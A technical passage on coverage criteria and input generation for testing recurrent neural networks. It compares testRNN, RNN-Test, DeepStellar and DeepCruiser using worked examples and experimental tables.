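A tester needs a criterion for whole sequences to tell whether the hidden state rose early and fell late or did the opposite. The hidden state can follow too many curves to list, so temporal coverage replaces each curve with a short string of letters. Huang and colleagues take this method from symbolic aggregate approximation, a technique for comparing time series.

The first operation is piecewise averaging. The tester divides a span of $v$ steps into $w$ equal segments and replaces each segment with its average:

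$$\hat{\xi}_j=\frac{w}{v}\sum_{t=t_1+\frac{v}{w}(j-1)}^{t_1+\frac{v}{w}j-1}\xi_t^{h}$$

Suppose the summary takes the values 0.2, 0.4, 1.0, 1.4, 2.0, 2.4, 1.1, 1.3, 0.3 and 0.5 over ten steps. Five segments of two steps have averages of 0.3, 1.2, 2.2, 1.2 and 0.4.

The tester then subtracts the training mean $\mu$ from each average and divides by the training standard deviation $\sigma$. With a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the five averages become about −1.1, 0, 1.25, 0 and −1. Finally, the tester cuts the range into intervals and gives each interval a letter. If the rescaled values follow a standard normal distribution, cuts at −0.43 and 0.43 make three letters about equally common. The example becomes *abcba*, which represents a curve that rises to a peak and falls.

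With a set of letters $\Gamma$, there are $|\Gamma|^w$ possible strings, and temporal coverage is the share of them that the tests produce:

$$\text{TC}=\frac{\text{number of different strings produced by }T}{|\Gamma|^{w}}$$

Three letters and five segments give $3^5=243$ patterns. The 21 steps of the digit window do not divide evenly by five, so neighbouring segments share a step in the formula that Huang and colleagues print (4 to 8, 8 to 12, and so on). The formula divides each sum of five values by four, but this does not affect the letters if the tester computes the training mean and standard deviation in the same way.

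Each input produces exactly one string for a given span, so a suite of $n$ inputs can cover at most $n$ patterns, and covering 243 patterns takes at least 243 inputs. One input can meet several boundary or step-wise conditions, so a suite can cover more of those conditions than it has inputs.

Averaging also hides short events. If a hidden state jumps for only one step of a four-step segment, the segment's letter may not change, even if that step determined the network's answer. Using more segments would reveal the jump, but the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of segments, and four letters over ten segments give 1,048,576 patterns.

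### Hidden state and cell state coverage

RNN-Test does not average over a vector. For hidden state coverage, Guo and colleagues count an element as covered if it is the largest in its vector. With $H$ for all the hidden-state elements of a network, across every step and layer, the definition is:

$$\text{HS\_C}=\frac{\left|\{e\in h : h\in H,\; e=\max(h)\}\right|}{|H|}$$

Guo and colleagues reason that a language model turns its hidden state into scores for the possible next words, and that the largest element of that state often has the most influence on which word scores highest. This is only a rule of thumb, because the output layer multiplies every element by a weight, so an element of 0.3 with a large weight can matter more than one of 0.9 with a small weight. An element near −1 may also be important, but it is almost never the largest.

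The ratio starts very low. For example, if a network has 10 steps and 2 layers, and each hidden state has 200 elements, one input produces 20 hidden-state vectors with 4,000 elements in total. Each vector has one largest element, barring ties, so the input covers 20 of the 4,000, or 0.5%. With $E$ elements per vector, a single input scores $1/E$, however many steps or layers the network has.

Whether coverage can rise from there depends on how the tester counts multiple inputs. Guo and colleagues include the batch, the inputs that the network processes together, in the size of $H$. If we take that definition literally, a second input adds 20 covered elements and another 4,000 to the denominator, so coverage stays at 0.5% however many inputs are added. For coverage to grow, the tester has to keep the denominator at 4,000 and count an element as covered once any input has made it the largest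 in its vector.

Even then, full coverage takes at least 200 inputs, since each input covers only one of the 200 elements in any given vector. If every element were equally likely to be the largest, the expected coverage after $n$ inputs would be:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{200}\right)^n$$

This comes to 39% after 100 inputs and 63% after 200. Coverage will probably grow more slowly in real networks, because some elements are large on most inputs while others rarely are. Guo and colleagues, who used only a few inputs, report that hidden state coverage stayed very low in all their experiments.

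Cell state coverage applies only to LSTMs. Guo and colleagues divide the range of $\tanh(c_t)$ into five sections and compute a separate figure for each:

$$\text{CS\_C}_i=\frac{\left|\{e\in c : c\in C,\; \tanh(e)\in \text{sec}_i\}\right|}{|C|}$$

Here $C$ contains all the cell-state elements. In the first version of RNN-Test, Guo and colleagues put the boundaries at −1, −0.8, −0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. A cell-state value of 0.52 has a tanh of about 0.48, so it falls in the fourth section. A value has to exceed about 1.1 to reach the top section. Most values fell near the centre in their experiments, so only the outer sections are informative to a tester.

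A single input puts each element in exactly one section, so the five figures always add up to 100%, and one can rise only if another falls. To measure coverage, the tester must again accumulate results across inputs, by recording every section that each element has fallen into. The example network has 20,000 combinations of element and section, and one input covers 4,000 of them.

The first version also had gate coverage, which applied the same counting to gate values, but Guo and colleagues dropped it from the later one. Huang and colleagues regard RNN-Test's criteria as special cases of boundary coverage. The definitions do not support this, because boundary coverage uses one summary of a whole vector, and a tester cannot work out from that summary which element is largest or how many elements lie in each section.

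### Comparison with neuron coverage

Huang and colleagues tested whether their criteria respond to variety in the inputs. For the digit network, they made 5,000 tests from 100 seeds of a single class, then another 5,000 from 100 seeds spread over ten classes. They did the same on networks for film reviews and videos, and used 10 seeds and 2,000 tests on a network that predicts how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. Each cell gives coverage with one class of seeds, then with several:

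| Network | Classes | Neuron coverage | Neuron boundary coverage | Boundary | Step-wise | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 → 10 | 0.93 → 1.00 | 0.41 → 0.77 | 0.10 → 0.95 | 0.43 → 0.86 | 0.38 → 0.79 |
| Film reviews | 1 → 2 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.23 → 0.81 | 0.45 → 0.54 | 0.24 → 0.64 |
| Molecules | 1 → 10 | 0.81 → 1.00 | 0.05 → 0.68 | 0.00 → 0.95 | 0.00 → 0.95 | 0.04 → 0.90 |
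| Videos | 1 → 10 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.07 → 0.36 | 0.00 → 0.58 | 0.00 → 0.58 | 0.16 → 0.67 |

On the digit network, boundary coverage rose from 2 to 20 of the 21 conditions. Neuron coverage had little room to rise because it was already nearly full with a single class. Part of the difference comes from the threshold. Huang and colleagues counted a hidden-state number as covered once it rose above 0, which is easy for a number that is positive about half the time. Neuron boundary coverage, which requires values below −0.7 or above 0.7, nearly doubled on the same network.

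Stricter thresholds do not help on every network. On the film-review network, neuron boundary coverage stayed at 1% because the hidden-state values fall in a narrow range. This somewhat supports the objection that refinements of neuron coverage are poorly suited to recurrent networks, but the problem may be the fixed cut-offs of ±0.7 rather than the narrow range itself. Cut-offs taken from the training data might have worked better.

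Neuron coverage also saturates when individual numbers are counted. In the first version of RNN-Test, Guo and colleagues treated each number in the language model's hidden states as a neuron, and coverage at a threshold of 0.5 still reached 90% with at most four inputs. This is roughly the expected result, because they rescaled the values before applying the threshold. If each number exceeds the threshold on half of all inputs, four inputs cover $1-0.5^4$, or 94%, of the numbers.

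The seed experiment provides little evidence about failures. In a classification task, a tester could also check whether the seeds are varied by counting their labels. The result is more useful as a check that the criteria react to different kinds of input, especially for tasks without labels.

Huang and colleagues also built a minimal suite for neuron coverage, in which removing any input would lower the coverage. On the digit network, a minimal suite with full neuron coverage had 10% boundary coverage, 0% step-wise coverage and 10% temporal coverage. The temporal figure is weak evidence, since a small suite cannot cover many of the 243 patterns whatever its inputs are. The step-wise figure is more convincing because 10% temporal coverage requires at least 24 inputs, and none of the suite's inputs produced a large change at any of the 21 steps.

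### Is temporal coverage the strongest criterion?

Huang and colleagues call one criterion weaker than another if every test suite scores at least as high on it as on the other. They claim that boundary and step-wise coverage are both weaker than temporal coverage, but that neither of these two is weaker than the other. A suite with 80% temporal coverage would then have at least 80% boundary coverage and 80% step-wise coverage. They limit the claim to ideal parameter settings and warn that measured figures may not follow it.

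The measured figures often don't. With one class of seeds, the digit network had 38% temporal coverage but only 10% boundary coverage. Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, ran testRNN on a network that recognises items of clothing, also with 21 boundary conditions, 21 step-wise conditions and 243 temporal patterns, and the ordering was reversed throughout:

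| Inputs generated | Boundary | Step-wise | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| 2,000 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.98 |

The thresholds are only part of the explanation. The digit experiments measured boundary coverage on the forget gate and temporal coverage on the hidden state, so covering every temporal pattern in the hidden state does not guarantee extreme values in the forget gate.

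The claim as Huang and colleagues state it fails even in more favourable settings. Suppose both criteria use the same summary, each segment is one step long, and the letter *c* means an extreme value. Full temporal coverage then guarantees full boundary coverage, since the 243 possible patterns include some with *c* at each position. But a suite that produces only the 32 patterns made of *a* and *b* would have temporal coverage of 32/243, or 13%, and boundary coverage of zero. A boundary threshold low enough for ordinary values to pass would restore the ordering, but boundary coverage would no longer measure extremes.

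A claim about full coverage only, like the one Du and colleagues make for transitions and states, is easier to defend. A tester who stops at 60% or 80% cannot use such a guarantee and has to measure each criterion separately.

### Cross-measurement with DeepStellar

Huang and colleagues extend the ordering to the abstract-state criteria, placing basic state coverage below boundary coverage and basic transition coverage below step-wise coverage. They tested this on the digit network by generating 100,000 tests from 100 seeds with each tool, reducing the results to minimal suites, and measuring each suite with both tools' criteria. Unlike its random method, testRNN's targeted method favours altered inputs that come closer to satisfying an unmet condition.

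| Source of the suite | Basic state | Basic transition | Weighted transition | Boundary | Step-wise | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| testRNN, random | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| testRNN, targeted | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepStellar, guided by states | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| DeepStellar, guided by transitions | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

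Huang and colleagues conclude that testRNN's suites do well on DeepStellar's criteria but not the other way round, and that this confirms their ordering. The first conclusion fits the table. DeepStellar's suites met at most 24% of the conditions on any of testRNN's criteria, while testRNN's suites came close to DeepStellar's on state coverage and equalled or beat them on transition coverage.

The table contradicts the ordering, though. The targeted suite met every boundary and step-wise condition but left 22% of the abstract states and 36% of the transitions unvisited. If basic state coverage were weaker than boundary coverage, 100% boundary coverage would guarantee 100% state coverage. Between the two testRNN rows, targeting raised boundary coverage from 57% to 100%, but state coverage did not change and transition coverage rose by one percentage point. On this network the two families seem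 to measure largely separate things, so a tester with enough time has a reason to use both.

Suite size may explain some of the gap between the tools. The targeted suite needed at least 243 inputs to reach full temporal coverage, and a larger suite has more chances to visit abstract states. Using minimal suites adds another bias, because minimizing a DeepStellar suite removes inputs that add no new states or transitions, even if they would have met new boundary conditions.

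Huang and colleagues also argue that testRNN's criteria leave more room to guide a search than DeepStellar's. The 100 seeds alone had 14% boundary, 38% step-wise and 24% temporal coverage on testRNN's criteria, compared with 45% basic state and 76% weighted transition coverage on DeepStellar's. But DeepStellar's basic transition coverage started at 11%, lower than any of testRNN's three, so the argument does not apply to all of DeepStellar's criteria.

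### Matching the criterion to the network

The choice depends mostly on which internal values the network has and whether its steps have a fixed meaning. The table is for the versions that Huang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues used in their main experiments:

| Criterion | Suitable networks | Needed from the training data | What the tester sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | LSTM | Lowest and highest average of the forget gate | Steps to test, threshold |
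| Step-wise | Any recurrent network | Lowest and highest change in the hidden state | Steps to test, threshold |
| Temporal | Any recurrent network | Mean and standard deviation of the hidden-state summary | Steps to test, segments, letters |
| Hidden state | Any recurrent network | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cell state | LSTM | Nothing | Limits of the five sections |

Guo and colleagues recommend either of their criteria for an LSTM, and hidden state coverage for a GRU or a plain recurrent network. Huang and colleagues developed testRNN for LSTMs, but its step-wise and temporal coverage use only hidden states, so their formulas work unchanged on a GRU. Boundary coverage would need a different gate, and the GRU's update gate is the obvious substitute.

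All five criteria suit images that a network reads row by row and recordings cut to a standard length, because a given time step, such as step 12, means roughly the same thing in every input. They suit sentences less well, and RNN-Test's denominator also changes with sentence length, as does the denominator of neuron coverage on an unrolled network. The abstract-state criteria are safer for text of varying length.

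testRNN needs one pass over the training data to find its ranges, but it has to keep only a few numbers afterwards, rather than a table of visited states. RNN-Test skips this pass, which makes it usable when the training data is unavailable. In exchange, a tester cannot tell from its figures whether a value is unusual for the network. A cell state in the top section counts the same whether training inputs put it there constantly or never.

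Thresholds can change coverage figures as much as the tests do. Huang and colleagues note that with lower thresholds or fewer letters, fewer tests are needed to meet the conditions, while stricter settings require a wider search. Suppose 100 inputs produce 100 different curves, each divided into five segments. With two letters, they could cover all 32 patterns. With three, they could cover at most 41% of the 243 patterns, and with four, at most 10% of 1,024.

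A threshold also has to fit the scale of the network. *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), an earlier description of the tool, sets the threshold for hidden-state changes at 6 in raw units. A change of 6 is large for a hidden state of 10 numbers but may be ordinary for one of 1,000. The later rescaling fixes this, although a single extreme training input can still stretch the range and make a threshold of 0.6 or 0.8 hard to reach.

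The number of inputs also affects the coverage figures. Guo and colleagues found that suites of equal size from different generation methods differed by less than 5% in coverage, so a tester comparing two methods has to give both the same number of inputs. The tester also has to check the percentages rather than rely on the tool's messages. In the run by Berthier and colleagues, the tool logged after 2,000 inputs that all test requirements were satisfied, although step-wise coverage was 24% and boundary coverage was 33%.

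## Generating inputs that raise coverage

After choosing a coverage criterion, a tester still has to find inputs that meet its conditions. DeepCruiser and DeepStellar change inputs at random and keep those that add coverage. testRNN also starts with random changes, then searches for inputs that come closer to meeting a particular unmet condition. RNN-Test uses the network's derivatives to calculate which change to make. All four need access to the network's internal values, so none works on a service that returns only a label or a transcript.

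### Keeping inputs that add coverage

DeepCruiser works from a queue of recordings, which at first contains only the seeds. Du and colleagues repeat the following steps until time runs out:

1. Take a recording from the queue.
2. Pick a random change that the recording's history still permits, and a random strength for it. If no permitted change remains, go back to step 1.
3. Apply the change, run the network on the result, and note the transcript and the abstract states.
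4. If the error rate of the transcript exceeds a threshold, save the recording as a failing test.
5. If the transcript passes, add the recording to the queue only if it raises coverage.

The error rate in step 4 can be the word error rate (WER), which is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the transcript, divided by the number of words in the reference. A recording with a small error still counts as a pass. For example, a five-word transcript with one wrong word has a WER of 0.2, which is below a threshold of 0.3. The recording can then return to the queue, and later changes can make the error worse.

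The tool never returns failing recordings to the queue. This keeps it from producing endless variants of one failure, but if only failing recordings reach a state, that state stays uncovered in the queue's records.

Du and colleagues chose changes that imitate ordinary recording conditions, and sorted them by what they affect:

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Volume | Make the recording louder or quieter; weaken high frequencies; weaken low frequencies |
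| Speed | Speed up or slow down; raise or lower the pitch |
| Clearness | Add white noise; extract the harmonic part of the sound |
| None of these | Trim silence from the ends; even out loud and quiet passages |

One mild change rarely makes speech hard to understand, but several together might. DeepCruiser therefore has a rule against piling up distortions. Let $T$ be the set of changes already made to a seed, $S$ one of the volume, speed and clearness groups, and $U$ the last group in the table. The next change $t$ must come from $S\cup U$ and satisfy:

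$$(\{t\}\cup S)\cap T=\emptyset$$

If the tool has slowed a recording down, it can't also raise the pitch, because both changes belong to the speed group, but it can still add white noise. A chain can have at most five changes, one from each of the three groups plus trimming and evening-out. Du and colleagues' written summary could also mean only one change in total to volume, speed or clearness, but the formula allows one of each.

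The rule limits how much DeepCruiser gains from its queue. A conventional fuzzer can build on the same input for thousands of rounds, whereas DeepCruiser has to return to a less altered recording after five changes at most. It can still try the changes at new strengths and in new orders, but the search stays close to the seeds.

Du and colleagues ran DeepCruiser for 12 hours from 100 seeds on DeepSpeech 0.3.0, using basic state coverage as the guide:

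| Grid $(k,m)$ | Coverage at the start | After 12 hours | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,10) | 26.1% | 43.2% | 17.1 | 66% |
| (3,20) | 20.1% | 40.5% | 20.4 | 102% |
| (3,50) | 12.3% | 36.2% | 23.9 | 194% |
| (3,100) | 5.5% | 28.4% | 22.9 | 416% |

The DeepCruiser paper concludes from the relative gains in coverage that the tool is more effective on finer grids. But those relative gains are larger mostly because coverage starts lower on finer grids. In percentage points, the gains are similar across grids and slightly smaller on the finest one. The experiment also has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the guidance.

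DeepStellar's experiments do include a baseline. The algorithm is almost the same, except that it makes several altered inputs each time it takes one from the queue. Du and colleagues used it only on their two digit networks, with image changes meant to leave the digit recognisable. They started from 100 seeds on a (3,10) grid and averaged five runs of six hours each. DeepTest, which uses neuron coverage on the unrolled network, served as a second comparison:

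| Network and criterion | Seeds | Random | DeepTest | Guided by states | Guided by transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, basic state | 54.6% | 86.2% | 65.4% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| LSTM, basic transition | 15.1% | 73.9% | 26.2% | 53.4% | 96.4% |
| GRU, basic state | 63.2% | 88.8% | 69.0% | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| GRU, basic transition | 14.4% | 71.8% | 21.3% | 42.8% | 93.9% |

Transition guidance clearly beat random testing on both criteria. State guidance covered far fewer transitions than random testing did, possibly because its queue was small. The state-guided run keeps an input only if it covers at least one new state among the LSTM's 632 trained states. Raising state coverage from 54.6% to 97.8% adds about 273 states, so the run kept at most about 273 new inputs. The transition-guided run added about 5,000 transitions and could keep up to that many inputs. A state-guided fuzzer soon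 has few new states left to find and keeps altering the same few hundred images.

Neither state guidance nor transition guidance helped much in reaching cells that training never visited. On the LSTM, 3-step boundary coverage ended at 1.5% with state guidance, 2.0% with transition guidance and 1.9% with random testing. Neither guiding criterion counts these cells, so a tester who wants to reach them should guide the queue by boundary coverage instead.

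The queue method needs only a way to change inputs and a way to measure coverage, so it is easy to reuse on other systems. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025) applies it to models that turn camera images into patterns of brain stimulation. The fuzzer adds an altered image $x'$ to the seed set $S$ only if $\text{Cov}(S\cup\{x'\})>\text{Cov}(S)$, and separately records stimulation patterns that break safety limits. The coverage function can use internal activations, output statistics or the distribution of violations.

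Fuzzers for network services face a problem similar to testing recurrent networks, because a server's response to a message can depend on the state of the session. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) explains that their methods don't carry over directly to models that make sequences of decisions, because session states are discrete, while these models usually have continuous states with many dimensions. DeepStellar solves this problem by grouping continuous states into abstract ones. The 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues describes similar groupings for reinforcement learning, where a model learns by acting and receiving rewards. One coverage criterion in the survey counts pairs of states and actions, much as DeepCruiser's input space coverage counts pairs of states and inputs.

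### Searching for one unmet condition

testRNN begins with a collection of seeds. Huang and colleagues take an input from it, alter the input at random, and put the result back whether or not it adds coverage. The tool also stores the original seed of each altered input, because the oracle compares the two. Unlike DeepCruiser, testRNN gives priority to inputs that have already caused an error, along with those that seem close to meeting an unmet condition.

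The random changes depend on the type of input:

- For images and video, the tool adds Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by a small random amount. It keeps the pixels of digit images within their valid range.
- For film reviews, it replaces words with synonyms, inserts words, swaps words or deletes them. These four edits come from EDA, a toolkit for producing extra training text.
- For molecules, it rewrites the text string that describes the structure. The usual notation, SMILES, allows several strings for one molecule, so ethanol can be CCO or OCC. The tool shuffles the order of the atoms and writes the string again.

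The molecule edits are the safest, because the new string always describes the same molecule. Huang and colleagues believe that the review edits also preserve meaning, but deleting "not" from a review would reverse its meaning.

Once random changes add little more coverage, testRNN turns to what Huang and colleagues call targeted mutation. This is an evolutionary search, meaning that it repeatedly selects the best candidates and makes altered copies of them:

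1. Choose an unmet condition and start a population with the existing test that is closest to meeting it.
2. Rank the population by distance from the condition and keep the best $k$ inputs as parents.
3. Make $n$ randomly altered copies of each parent, and form a new population from the parents and the copies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until an input meets the condition or the search reaches its limit on rounds.

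With five parents and 20 copies of each, a full round takes 100 runs of the network. Because the parents stay in the population, the best distance never gets worse from one round to the next.

The fitness function supplies the distance. For boundary and step-wise coverage it is simply the gap between the threshold and the current value:

$$J_{BC}(x)=\alpha_{\max}-N_m(\xi_t^f)\qquad J_{SC}(x)=\alpha_{SC}-N_m(\Delta\xi_t^h)$$

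Suppose the condition requires a rescaled forget-gate average of at least 0.8 at step 10, and the best existing test reaches 0.65, which gives it a fitness of 0.15. An altered copy that reaches 0.72 has a fitness of 0.08 and will probably become a parent in the next round. A queue guided by boundary coverage would discard this copy unless it met some other new condition, because 0.72 is still below the threshold.

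Temporal coverage needs a distance between a curve and a string of letters. Let $u_j=[u_l,u_r]$ be the interval for the letter that the target string requires in segment $j$. The distance is zero if the segment's rescaled average $z_j$ lies inside the interval, and otherwise it is the gap to the nearer end:

$$J_{TC}(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{w}\text{dist}(z_j,u_j)\qquad \text{dist}(z_j,u_j)=\begin{cases}z_j-u_r & \text{if } z_j>u_r\\ u_l-z_j & \text{if } z_j<u_l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

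Huang and colleagues give the example of a test with the pattern *acbab* and a target of *bbcca*. With symbol boundaries at −0.43 and 0.43, suitable segment means would be −0.9, 1.1, 0.1, −0.6 and 0.2:

| Segment | Mean | Current letter | Target letter | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | a | b | −0.43 − (−0.9) = 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.1 | c | b | 1.1 − 0.43 = 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.1 | b | c | 0.43 − 0.1 = 0.33 |
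| 4 | −0.6 | a | c | 0.43 − (−0.6) = 1.03 |
| 5 | 0.2 | b | a | 0.2 − (−0.43) = 0.63 |

The fitness is 0.47 + 0.67 + 0.33 + 1.03 + 0.63 = 3.13. If an altered copy has means of −0.6, 0.8, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.0, its pattern is still *acbab*, so it adds no temporal coverage, but its fitness falls to 2.03. The search can therefore build on a change that does not show up in a coverage count.

Evolutionary searches usually include crossover, which combines parts of two parents into a new candidate. Huang and colleagues leave it out because the inputs of recurrent networks are usually discrete, and a combination of two valid inputs may be meaningless. For example, CCO and OCC both describe ethanol, but splicing the start of the first onto the end of the second can give CCC, which describes propane. The argument is weaker for images, where crossover might have helped. Every member of a population descends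 from the same test, so two noisy versions of one digit could exchange rows and still produce a noisy version of that digit.

Huang and colleagues compared random changes alone with the full method, starting from 200 seeds and averaging five runs. Each cell gives coverage with random changes, then with targeted mutation:

| Network | Tests | Boundary | Step-wise | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
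| Digits | 10,000 | 0.57 → 1.00 | 0.52 → 1.00 | 0.66 → 0.79 |
| Film reviews | 10,000 | 0.84 → 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.58 | 0.77 → 0.82 |
| Molecules | 2,000 | 0.95 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Videos | 10,000 | 0.82 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 1.00 | 0.31 → 0.66 |

Targeted mutation met every boundary condition on all four networks. A fitness function should help most with these conditions, since the search has to move only one number past a threshold. Temporal patterns are harder because a change that corrects one segment also affects the later ones through the hidden state.

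The molecule network gained little, partly because random changes had already covered nearly everything. The way the tool rewrites strings may be another reason. Selection works only if copies resemble their parents in the property that the fitness function measures. If the tool shuffles the atoms completely each time, a copy of a good parent is no closer to the target than a copy of a bad one, and the evolutionary search becomes random sampling.

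Noise has the opposite problem because it builds up over many rounds. Unlike DeepCruiser, testRNN doesn't limit successive changes. It measures an input's distance from the original seed to decide whether an error counts as adversarial, but its main algorithm adds the input to the test suite either way. A very noisy image can therefore raise coverage even if it is too far from the seed to count as a failure.

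### Following the gradient

Guo and colleagues replace random changes in RNN-Test with gradient ascent. The gradient of a quantity with respect to an input shows how much the quantity would rise or fall if each number in the input increased slightly. A small step along the gradient raises the quantity as fast as possible. Conventional adversarial attacks often use the gradient of the network's prediction error, whereas RNN-Test uses a sum of internal values:

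$$\text{obj}=\underbrace{\sum_{l\in L}\left(h_{t-1}^{l}+c_t^{l}-h_t^{l}\right)}_{\text{adversary search}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k=0}^{m}e_k}_{\text{coverage guidance}}$$

Here $L$ is the set of layers and $t$ is a randomly chosen step. The states are vectors, so the tester must sum their entries to get a single number. For inputs with hundreds of steps, Guo and colleagues suggest using several steps instead of one. The search itself needs no correct label or transcript, so it is easy to use on networks that produce text.

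TensorFlow's standard recurrent layers returned only some of these values: the last layer's hidden states at every step, and every layer's states at the last step. Guo and colleagues therefore wrapped the basic recurrent cell in about 20 lines of Python that store all the values without altering the calculation.

The adversary-search term pushes the previous hidden state and the current cell state up and the current hidden state down. These values normally rise together, so Guo and colleagues expect unusual combinations of them to cause unusual behaviour. Every input satisfies the equation $h_t=o_t*\tanh(c_t)$, so the search can only look for uncommon values that are consistent with it, though the researchers describe this as violating the network's internal dependencies.

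A cell-state entry of 0.52 with an output gate of 0.5 gives a hidden-state entry of about 0.24, so the difference $c_t-h_t$ is 0.28. Lowering the output gate to 0.1 raises the difference to 0.47. Keeping the gate at 0.5 and raising the cell state to 1.5 increases it to 1.05. Since the cell state can grow well beyond 1 while the hidden state cannot, the objective may often reward a large cell state more than a real mismatch between the two.

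The previous hidden state may also contribute nothing to the gradient. A network that reads in one direction computes $h_{t-1}$ before it reads the word at step $t$, so if the tester changes only that word, the gradient of this part is zero. This part can contribute only if the tester also changes earlier steps or the network reads the input in both directions.

The coverage-guidance term raises $m$ states that are close to becoming covered. For hidden state coverage, these are elements that are almost the largest in their vector. For cell state coverage, they are elements just outside one of the extreme sections. Choosing nearly covered states raises coverage sooner than choosing uncovered states at random.

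Maximizing the printed sum does not always raise coverage. If the largest element of a vector is 0.61 and the search raises the next one from 0.58, the same change may also raise the largest, leaving coverage unchanged. Subtracting the largest element from the objective would target the gap between the two. Maximizing the sum also raises every chosen cell state, so a value just above the lowest section moves further from it. To cover that section, a tester has to reverse the sign for those elements.

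Guo and colleagues checked whether the coverage term leads the search to different kinds of change. For one input to each of three networks, they plotted the changes produced by each term alone and by both together, and saw no evident similarity between the resulting groups of changes. The plots are only weak evidence of a difference, because they were made with t-SNE, which reduces long vectors to points on a page but can distort the distances between groups.

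RNN-Test can add the calculated change directly to a speech recording, but text needs another stage. A language network represents each word by an embedding, a vector that it learns in training, and a gradient step from one embedding almost always lands at a point that belongs to no word. RNN-Test turns that point into a real word as follows:

1. Choose one word in the sentence and compute the gradient for its embedding.
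2. Add the gradient to the embedding and find the nearest embedding in the vocabulary.
3. If the nearest embedding belongs to a different word, replace the original word with it and stop.
4. If the nearest embedding is still the original word's, multiply the gradient by 2, then 3, and so on up to a fixed maximum, checking for a new nearest word each time.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "movie" at (1.0, 1.0) and "film" at (1.4, 1.2), and the gradient were (0.1, 0.1). Adding the gradient to "movie" gives (1.1, 1.1), which is closer to "movie" (0.14) than to "film" (0.32), so the word stays the same. Adding twice the gradient gives (1.2, 1.2), which is closer to "film" (0.20) than to "movie" (0.28), so RNN-Test replaces "movie" with "film". The algorithm as printed keeps distances from earlier steps in the list that it searches for a minimum, so a reimplementation should clear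 the list before each step.

Replacing the calculated point with a real word can change the direction of the step. In the example, the gradient points equally along both dimensions, but the move from "movie" to "film" is twice as large in the first as in the second. The word may therefore raise the objective less than the calculated point would, or even lower it, and the algorithm doesn't check for this. Computing the objective for the five or ten nearest words and choosing the best would take only a few extra runs.

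The nearest word also needn't have a similar meaning. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, RNN-Test replaced "Monday" in "no it was n't black Monday" with a dollar sign. On their spelling-correction network, which reads characters, RNN-Test changed "like" to "ltke". Guo and colleagues suspect that the small number of characters and the large distances between their embeddings limited the search on that network.

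### Choosing a method

The choice depends on how much access the tester has to the network, the type of input and the time available:

| | Queue | Evolutionary search | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | DeepCruiser, DeepStellar | testRNN | RNN-Test |
| Access | Hidden states, training data | Gate and hidden-state values, training data | Hidden and cell states, derivatives, embeddings for text |
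| Work per attempt | One run of the network | Up to $k \times n$ runs per round | One forward and one backward pass, plus a vocabulary search for text |
| Discrete inputs | Suitable, given valid edits | Suitable, if small edits have small effects | Indirect, through the nearest embedding |
| Typical way of stalling | No passing input adds coverage | No altered copy comes closer to the condition | The gradient is tiny, or the nearest word doesn't change |

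The need for derivatives can be an obstacle. Speech recognisers usually convert sound into numerical features before passing them to the network. RNN-Test can change the recording only by tracing the gradient back through this conversion, so every stage of the conversion must be differentiable. DeepCruiser changes the recording without using any details of the conversion.

Published timings give only a rough idea of how long it takes to generate inputs, because they depend on the hardware, the network and the type of attack. RNN-Test took an average of 3 seconds per adversarial input on a language model, 11 on the spelling corrector and 24 on DeepSpeech, using a computer with one consumer graphics card. In its fastest six-hour run, DeepStellar found 87,596 distinct failing images, or about four per second, but it ran on a server with four much more powerful cards and tested a network with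 fewer than 82,000 trainable parameters, compared with about 123 million in DeepSpeech 0.1.1. Du and colleagues used 48 days of graphics-card time to make 1,100 recordings that force DeepSpeech to output chosen commands, or about an hour per recording.

A tester can also combine the methods. testRNN's boundary fitness is an average of forget-gate values, so it has a gradient. For images or sound, a tester could follow that gradient towards the threshold instead of trying a hundred randomly altered copies. For text, random edits have the advantage that every candidate consists of real words.

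When coverage stops rising, the tester has to work out whether the remaining conditions are impossible or just hard to reach. Huang and colleagues suggest that some of DeepStellar's conditions may be infeasible because coverage stayed below 100% in their comparison. But basic state and transition coverage count only states and transitions that training inputs produced, so at least one valid input reaches each of them. Small changes to the 100 chosen seeds may be unable to reach the uncovered ones, which is a limit of the search rather than the criterion.

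testRNN's own conditions have no such guarantee. All tested steps share one range for the forget gate, so if the gate always closes around step 20, perhaps no valid image can bring it to 80% of a range whose top comes from step 8. Temporal patterns can be impossible too, but low coverage doesn't prove it. Targeted mutation covered 79% of the patterns on the digit network with 10,000 tests, but all of them with the 100,000 tests of the DeepStellar comparison.

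A short film review used as a seed can make some coverage conditions impossible to meet. Padding fills the start of the input, so a 50-word review occupies only steps 451 to 500. Changing its words cannot cause a large jump at step 420, where the network is still reading zeros. This probably contributed to the low step-wise coverage of 58%, and adding longer reviews to the seeds would help more than extra rounds of search.

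Gradient ascent can stall even when a suitable input exists. If an LSTM's input gate is at 0.01, a change to the current input has almost no effect on the cell state, so the gradient is close to zero. In text, the search may also reach its maximum step without reaching a new word. When Guo and colleagues used only the coverage term on their language model, RNN-Test produced no adversarial input for about 3% to 5% of the test set.

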